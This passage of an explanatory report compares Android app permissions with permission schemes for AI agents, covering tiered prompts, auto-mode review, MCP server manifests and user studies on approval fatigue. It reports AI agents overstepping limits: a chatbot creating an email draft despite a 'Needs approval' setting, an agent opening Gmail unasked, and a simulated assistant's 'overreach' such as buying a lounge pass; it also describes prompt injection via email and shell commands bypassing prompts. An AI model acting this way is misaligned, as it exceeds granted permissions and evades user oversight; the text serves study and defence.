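Users can also write their own rules to allow a call, deny it or require a prompt. A rule can cover a whole tool or only calls with certain arguments. For example, `Bash(git push *)` matches shell commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad rule that denies a group of commands overrides a narrower rule that allows one of them.

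According to Anthropic, Claude Code offers to remember an approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. Android's grouped prompts don't meet this standard.

These tiers now determine the prompts for only some users. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that sessions on several of the company's subscription plans start in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. By default, the second model blocks actions such as mass deletion from cloud storage and sending sensitive data to outside services. Users still see a prompt when a rule requires one. Unlike a fixed tier, the second model can consider the user's request, but it can make mistakes, and Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety.

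### Android's own tools for agents

Google has begun to let agents use Android apps directly. In February 2026, the Android Developers Blog introduced AppFunctions, an early test feature that lets apps offer functions to assistants such as Google's Gemini. For example, a note-taking app could offer a function that creates a note. Android Developers' *Overview of AppFunctions* calls these functions the mobile equivalent of MCP tools. The connection to Gemini was still in a private trial in May, according to Android Developers.

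An agent needs the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission to find and call these functions. In the e Foundation's copy of Android's code, the permission's protection level is internal\|privileged, which limits it to factory-installed apps on the manufacturer's allowlist. An agent downloaded from a store therefore can't get the permission, and its user can't grant it.

Google first tied the permission to the phone's assistant role. A later change, which the e Foundation also hosts, replaced the role flag with the privileged flag. In both versions, the protection level depends on which app calls the function, not on what the function does. Creating a note and paying a bill would require the same permission, so the agent or the app that offers the function would need a separate check to distinguish them.

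A second permission, BIND_APP_FUNCTION_SERVICE, protects the app that offers the functions. According to Android Developers, the app must require this permission from whatever connects to its service. The e Foundation's copy lists it as a signature permission, so, as with autofill services, other apps can't bypass the system and call the functions directly.

### What researchers propose and what companies sell

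Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 research papers and systems that let permissions vary from user to user. They counted the ways in which a user can state what an agent may do:

| What the user does | Systems |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because the system predicts the rules | 5 |
| Writes instructions in ordinary language | 6 |
| Picks from fixed choices, as on a phone | 5 |
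| Labels data as private or public | 3 |
| Writes structured rules | 2 |
| Writes any rule, including program code | 1 |

The numbers add up to 22 because one system offers two methods. Phone-style choices are only one of several approaches in research. Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These were more uniform, with four of the five offering fixed choices.

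The products tended to ask users to approve either every action or none, and ChatGPT could do either, depending on the mode. In its ordinary chat mode, it asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to approve any in advance. In agent mode, where it controlled a browser on a remote computer, they found no permissions to set, and it opened Gmail without asking.

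A setting's name also did not always match what it did. The researchers set the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval" for creating email drafts, but it created one without asking. The browser's log marked the call as requiring no approval, and the researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. The log is good evidence that the product skipped the approval prompt, but Claude's answer is weaker evidence of why, because a model can be wrong about its own behaviour and the researchers could not inspect the product's code.

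A draft is a minor case, since nobody receives it, and many users would gladly skip that prompt. But they could turn off the automatic approval only by blocking the tool, so they had less control than the setting's name suggested.

Only six of the 21 research systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Most of the commercial agents did better on this, and Android has let users do it from its settings page since Android 6. This option matters more when permissions last longer, because a mistaken approval then affects every later call.

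### Thirty calls by a mail assistant

Suppose the mail assistant makes 30 tool calls while working through the inbox. It reads 18 messages, writes six drafts, sends four emails, deletes one old conversation and runs one shell command to unpack an attachment. The runtime's designer considers sending, deleting and running shell commands risky. The user approves everything, and the assistant sends its first email before it deletes anything.

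| When the assistant asks | Prompts | Risky calls without their own prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before every call | 30 | None |
| Before every risky call | 6 | None |
| Once for each risky tool | 3 | 3 sends |
| Once for mail as a group, and once for the shell | 2 | 3 sends and the deletion |

SemaClaw applies the first rule if the user installed the mail and shell tools herself. The last rule works like an Android permission group. When the assistant asks to send its first email, the user grants it access to "mail", and that grant also covers the deletion a few minutes later.

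Making grants last longer accounts for the entire drop from six prompts to three. The user still decides about sending, deleting and the shell separately, but she is prompted for only the first of the four emails. Making the grant broader reduces the prompts from three to two by removing the prompt for the only call that deletes her mail.

A designer can set a grant's breadth and duration separately. A prompt could ask about "mail" as a group but cover only one call. The user would then see six prompts again, each less informative than one that named the tool. A grant can also be narrow and lasting. Suppose three of the four emails go to the same colleague and one goes to a stranger. If each approval to send covers one recipient, the user sees four prompts: two for sending, one for the deletion and one for the shell. That is two fewer than asking before every risky call, and the email to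 the stranger still gets its own prompt.

The duration of a grant matters even more when work is repeated. If the assistant does the same work in five sessions, asking before every risky call produces 30 prompts. Granting permission for each risky tool produces 15 prompts if the grants end with each session, but only three if they are permanent. Grouping the mail tools under permanent grants would save one prompt across all five sessions. In this example, longer grants reduce interruptions far more than broader ones, though a permanent grant also leaves more time for misuse.

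These counts show that rules with few prompts can lead to quite different losses of control, though they don't show which rule is safest. One unseen deletion might matter even if three unseen emails to a colleague don't.

### Where the comparison with Android weakens

The risk of a tool call depends heavily on its arguments. The same tool can email a colleague about lunch or email a stranger a bank statement. Android has this problem too, since WRITE_CONTACTS covers both harmless and harmful changes. But an app's developer has usually written the code that determines what to change, and researchers can examine that code before anyone installs the app. By contrast, an agent's model generates the arguments while the agent is running. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same written instructions for a task can lead to different tool calls, depending on the model and the surrounding text.

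One response, which the MCP specification recommends, is to show the arguments to the user. Another is to write rules about them, but such rules are easy to get wrong. Anthropic's example is a rule meant to let curl, a program that fetches web pages, contact only GitHub. The rule misses links on other sites that redirect to GitHub, addresses stored under another name earlier in the command, and harmless variations in how someone might type the same request. Noyan's permission for web requests has a related limit because it covers both the company's own network and the public internet. A ban on combining it with database access would therefore also block legitimate internal work.

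A shell tool is even harder to classify, because it can do the work of nearly every other tool. The mail assistant could use it to list files, delete them or send them to a server. If the designer puts the shell in a low-risk tier, the agent can use it to bypass the prompts for deleting and sending, but in a high-risk tier, the user has to approve even harmless commands. No Android permission that an ordinary app can get through a prompt is nearly as broad.

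Claude Code sorts shell commands instead of treating the shell as one tool. It runs a fixed set of read-only commands without asking for permission, such as listing a folder or searching a file. The program "find" is in this set, but Claude Code asks before running it with the option that deletes what it finds. It also asks about any command it can't fully analyse and any command longer than 10,000 characters. The same program can often be run in another form that a rule doesn't recognize, so Anthropic recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold however the command is written.

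The biggest difference from Android is that outside text can steer an agent. A language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions hidden in an email or a web page. Hiding instructions this way is an attack called prompt injection. An Android messaging app normally just displays a text that asks for the user's contacts, but an AI mail assistant might act on such a request. If a stranger's email tells the assistant to forward the user's bank statements, it could do so using tools the user has approved.

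Android's sandbox also keeps apps from reading each other's data, while an agent usually puts the results of all its tools into one context. Text from one tool can then affect how the agent uses the others. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents they studied mixed trusted and untrusted text this way.

Each of the mail assistant's 18 read operations can bring in hostile instructions that make the next email or shell command more dangerous. Most schemes would still put these operations in the lowest tier, because they change nothing in the mailbox. The harm comes from a combination of tools, much as Kirin's rules flag apps for combinations of permissions, but here the attacker only has to send one email and needs no app on the device.

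A fixed tier can't reflect that sending an email may be fairly safe before an agent reads a stranger's message and risky afterwards. A client could instead track what the agent has read and require approval for outgoing messages once that includes untrusted text. But a mail assistant would read untrusted text almost immediately, so the user would end up approving nearly every email it sends.

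## Tests of permission schemes for AI agents

Between November 2025 and November 2026, several research groups tested permission schemes for agents, some on real MCP servers and others with people supervising an agent. Their results are relevant to two problems with fixed tiers: a tool's risk depends on its arguments, and users have little attention to spare.

### Android's vocabulary without its levels

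Many MCP servers run as ordinary programs on the user's computer and can do whatever the user can do there. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) built a permission system for these servers in *AgentBound*, starting from Android's permissions.

They first collected 16 uses of agents, such as tutoring, legal drafting and personal assistance, from 11 research papers. For each use, they identified the technical actions the agent has to take and matched each one to the closest Android permission. For example, they matched searching the web to INTERNET, and a personal assistant also needed READ_CALENDAR and the permissions to read and write shared files.

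MCP servers mostly run on desktop computers, so the researchers compared this list with the permission system of Apple's macOS. They removed permissions tied to phone hardware, such as BODY_SENSORS, and merged others, such as precise and approximate location. Then they added permissions that desktop programs need, including those to run commands, use the clipboard and read environment variables (settings that a computer passes to its programs). The finished list has 18 entries.

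Bühler and colleagues did not give the entries on their list protection levels such as Android's "normal" and "dangerous". A server starts with no access, and its developer declares the entries it needs in a manifest. These entries are about as broad as Android permissions, but the user approves a much narrower version of each, such as reading one particular folder or contacting one web address. The server runs in a container, an isolated environment that enforces these limits.

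To see what real servers need, the researchers took 296 of the most popular ones and had language models read their code and write the manifests. They did this twice, once with their own list and once with Android's:

| Access | Servers, own list | Servers, Android's list |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing network access (INTERNET on Android) | 83.1% | 90.5% |
| Reading environment variables | 79.6% | No equivalent |
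| Reading files | 74.1% | 50.3% |
| Writing files | 49.3% | 40.8% |

The servers were the same in both columns, so the number that seem to need a given type of access depends partly on which list of permissions is used. With Android's list, the models also assigned rare phone permissions, such as reading text messages or using the camera, to a few servers (under 2 percent for each permission). On inspection, these were false positives. The servers controlled a phone plugged into the computer, so they needed permission to run commands, which is far more powerful than permission to read text messages.

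### How accurate the manifests were

Bühler and colleagues sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers and asked whether the manifests were correct. About 74 percent did not reply. Seventeen developers accepted the manifest, four rejected it and four were still discussing it. The reported accuracy of 80.9 percent is therefore 17 of the 21 settled cases, and with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from about 60 to 90 percent. Developers who replied may also differ from those who didn't.

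None of the developers pointed out a missing permission, but a more careful check found omissions. Two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 of the servers and compared them with the generated ones. They agreed on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions, or 96 percent. A high rate is easy to reach here because most servers need only a few permissions, so most of the correct answers are "no". Twenty of the 48 manifests contained at least one difference, and 23 of the 29 differences were permissions the model had left out. In this system an omission is usually the safer mistake, since the server fails instead of gaining access it should not have.

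One developer objected that a server should be able to read only the environment variables it uses, by name. Environment variables often contain secret keys for other services. Bühler and colleagues agreed and replied that their system asks the user to approve the specific variables when the server runs. Android's contact picker narrows READ_CONTACTS in a similar way.

The researchers also ran malicious servers under the system. The system stopped nine attacks in which a server tried to use files, commands or web addresses it had no permission to use, and it added less than a millisecond to a typical operation. It did not stop misuse of permissions the server had been given, such as changing the details of a transaction that a tool was allowed to make, or abusing a database that the server legitimately needed. A tester approved the narrow permissions in these tests, so the results show how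 much well-chosen limits can stop, but ordinary users might choose worse ones.

### A permission that most tools need

If 83 percent of servers need network access, a warning about it gives users little information about any one server. Android's INTERNET permission had the same problem. Even if every malicious server used the network, a server with the warning would be only 1.2 times as likely to be malicious as one picked at random.

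Checking for combinations of permissions, as Kirin did on early Android phones, doesn't help much here either. Since 83.1 percent of the servers need network access and 74.1 percent read files, at least 57.2 percent do both, so a rule against that pair would flag most of them.

Nearly every server uses the network, so a network permission is informative only if it names the addresses the server may contact. A permission to contact only the map company's address applies to very few servers, and a container can enforce it. In one test, a map server had been altered to send its requests elsewhere, and the address limit blocked them. A permission can therefore be useful as a limit even if it is useless as a warning. Tools such as general web browsers are an exception because they must be able to contact any address.

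### Rules that people write in advance

Users are the obvious candidates to choose these narrower limits because they know what they want the agent to do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people without a software background protect themselves better when they write rules in advance.

In August 2026, 113 people in the United States supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan calls these "overreach".

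One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, a model had allowed eight actions in advance, and participants decided on the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote four rules |
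|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 32). The gap between the rule-writing and model-review groups was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

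The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about overreach, and people approved 133 of them, or 67 percent. The group that saw every action approved only 40 percent of the same kinds of requests. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead, only 15 did so automatically.

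People who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, which may explain part of the difference in approvals. But this can't explain why 60 percent of all overreach went ahead in the third group, because that figure includes everyone. Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, since the group with the most prompts blocked the most. Perhaps setting rules made people feel protected, although Yan did not test this.

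The study has other limits. No real money or messages were at stake, and participants sometimes welcomed the assistant's extra actions. All 31 people in the third group who were asked about a call to the airport approved it. Yan also recruited more people for the third group after the random assignment had ended, though the results from the original sample were similar.

The four categories were also coarse. "Deleting something" covered both a duplicate itinerary, which the task required deleting, and an old timesheet, which should have been left alone, so neither "allow" nor "never" fitted both. Another problem was that people wrote their rules in advance. For accessing private information, 23 of 35 chose "ask", not knowing that every such attempt that day would be overreach.

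### Narrow choices offered with a request

People seem more willing to commit to a rule when the system drafts a narrow one for them during a task. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that offers choices such as "always allow searches in this folder" instead of "always allow searches".

ConLeash describes each tool call by four properties: where its input comes from (*i*), where its output goes (*o*), how sensitive the data is (*s*), and what effects the call has (*e*). An earlier approval with the limits *i′*, *o′*, *s′* and *e′* covers a new call only if

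*i* ≤ *i′*, *o* ≤ *o′*, *s* ≤ *s′* and *e* ⊆ *e′*,

where ≤ means "no broader or more sensitive than" and ⊆ means that the call has no effects beyond the approved ones. If any of the four conditions fails, ConLeash asks again. For example, permission to search a sales folder does not cover a search of the whole home folder, even though both use the same tool.

Reading a secret file on the user's own computer involves more sensitive data than emailing a public brochure, but the email sends data further. Neither call falls within the other's limits, so approving one never approves the other. A single scale of risk would instead have to rank one call above the other or treat them as equal.

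Li and colleagues compared ConLeash with ordinary prompts that approve a whole tool. Sixteen people each did three tasks with one system and three with the other. They chose a lasting approval in 46.3 percent of decisions with ConLeash and in 13.3 percent with the ordinary prompts, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. Participants also typed 48 prohibitions, such as never sending a particular tax form to others. ConLeash enforced 45 of them correctly, and the three failures came from vague instructions such as "don't touch my photos".

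This experiment comes closer than the others to directly testing coarse against fine approval, but it was small and measured which options people chose. A larger number of lasting approvals is safer only if their limits are narrow and people refuse requests that unreasonably exceed them.

In 50 recorded work sessions, Li and colleagues found 291 tool calls that went beyond an earlier approval. ConLeash detected 278, a scheme that approves whole tools detected none, and Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers labelled the calls using ConLeash's definition of a limit. Auto mode checks for dangerous actions, and a call can exceed an earlier approval without being dangerous, for example when an agent moves on to a second project.

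### How closely people read agents' prompts

Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Phone users in the study by Cao and colleagues granted about 83 percent of requests. Most of an agent's commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. A better test is whether users notice dangerous commands.

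Anthropic tested how well people and its automated reviewer catch dangerous commands. The website Hyrax reports that people caught only 143 of 1,053 (13.6 percent), while the reviewer caught 937 (89 percent). People blocked about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic sells the reviewer, so an independent test would be more convincing. If the figures are right, fatigue is only part of the problem, since people missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

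People who work with these agents also describe becoming less attentive to permission requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 21 percent said they approved by default, and 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Phone users had overstated their caution in surveys, so the real share of careful readers is probably below 48 percent.

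Code review shows a similar pattern. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that reviewers of agent-written code approved more of it over time while writing 28 percent fewer comments. The paper presents declining effort as a better explanation than reviewers learning that the code was good, because the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most.

Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. In 31 reports, another cause was a prompt that showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files. These figures don't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because sessions in which nothing went wrong aren't reported. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)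 cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so they may be replacing one kind of oversight with another.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking about everything can be less safe than asking selectively. The figures from Anthropic's test give a rough idea of when this would be true. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands, and its user catches 17 percent of the dangerous ones in the first 50 prompts and 5 percent after that. If the agent asks about every command, she catches 8 percent on average:

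(50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 8%

If the agent asks the user about only the 50 commands that look riskiest, she catches 17 percent of the dangerous commands among them and none of the others. She catches 8 percent when asked about every command, so asking selectively is safer if those 50 include more than 47 percent of the dangerous commands (8/17). A tier scheme can therefore be safer than asking about everything even if it sorts imperfectly, though in this example the user misses most of the dangerous commands either way.

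### Showing the result of an action

More informative prompts could help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies harm that builds up over several steps. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the final request looks wrong.

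The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person judged six unsafe requests and six legitimate ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
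| The same facts, with their combined result spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Spelling out the result seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference from the log ranged from about 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more, so it may have had no effect. Half the requests were unsafe, far more than in ordinary use, which probably kept people alert.

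These results fit the evidence from phones that a prompt's wording affects how well people understand it. But better prompts take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take almost two hours, so the most informative prompts are practical only if something else first reduces their number.

### Predicting what the user would choose

A model that learned each user's preferences could answer many permission prompts for them. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Participants read about tasks in areas such as travel, finance and entertainment, and decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a tool. They could answer "always", "never", or yes or no for that time only.

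Of the participants, 97 percent shared data that the task didn't need at least once. When they mistakenly believed that the data the assistant requested was necessary, they shared it 78 percent of the time. Their choices also varied within an area, which a single permission for "travel data", for example, would have hidden. For travel tasks, people chose "always" for 44 percent of requests involving a calendar but only 18 percent of those involving online file storage, which contained documents such as passport scans.

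Wu and colleagues then built a program that combined a language model, which was given each person's earlier answers, with a method for finding people who had answered similarly. The program predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly. It was right 94.4 percent of the time on the 25.9 percent of requests where it was most confident.

The program's 85.1 percent score comes from a test that included only "always" and "never" answers. Because 69 percent of those answers were "always", a program that shared everything would have scored 69 percent. Without any record of a user's earlier choices, the program scored 66.9 percent. At full coverage, it would also have shared 15 percent of the data that people had said it should never share.

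The test also left out less settled decisions. For data that the tasks needed, participants chose "always" or "never" in only about 45 percent of cases and wanted the assistant to ask again in the rest. This resembles the many "ask" rules in Yan's study. A program trained on firm preferences can't predict what people will want when they have put off deciding.

The program's predictions were least accurate for some of the most sensitive data. It was right every time about fitness goals, but only 59 percent of the time about payment details and 62 percent about personal identification numbers. In most of its mistakes with payment details, it withheld data the user would have shared, which protects privacy but can stop a purchase.

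The training data could be worse in practice than in this experiment. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than stable preferences. If people approve 97 percent of prompts, a model that always approves would match 97 percent of their answers but never stop a dangerous command.

Prediction doesn't remove the need for tiers either. Wu and colleagues expect users to make the uncertain decisions themselves, so a working system would sort requests into those it allows, those it refuses and those it asks the user about. The boundaries between these tiers would depend on the user and the situation as well as the tool.

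### The case for fixed limits

Supporters of fixed, enforceable limits mainly argue that hostile text can't change what those limits allow. An email that deceives the agent may also deceive a second model that reviews the agent's actions, but a container that blocks an address will block it whatever the email says. Michael and Roesner regard enforcement without a model as more predictable and robust, and Li and colleagues add that users can't easily inspect or adjust a model's judgement. When Li and colleagues described a case in which auto mode would approve an action and ConLeash would ask, all 16 participants said they would trust ConLeash, though this preference doesn't show which system is safer.

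Fixed limits still depend on sorting actions correctly, and designers often use a model for that too. ConLeash uses one to describe each call before applying its fixed rules. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their descriptions, and found that a "never" rule based on its labels would have missed 14 percent of the tools it was meant to block. When Yan ran the model repeatedly on ten difficult tools, its action labels changed for five of them. Yan concludes that such a model should support fixed enforcement, not replace it.

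Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 research systems and found none that fully combined low user effort, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that doesn't rely on a model. A designer who wants precise limits usually has to ask someone to write them, and Yan's participants mostly put off deciding on them.

A fixed default can help with this. In Yan's experiment, the group that wrote rules let through 36 of 70 attempts to access private information. If the system had blocked that category by default and nobody had changed the setting, the group would have blocked 133 of 245 cases of overreach instead of 97. That is 54 percent, about the same as the group with model review. The default would not have blocked any action the tasks required, but Yan's simulated day made this unusually easy because none of its tasks required private information. An assistant that has to find a flight confirmation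 in someone's messages would need an exception, and the user or designer would have to decide how narrow to make it.
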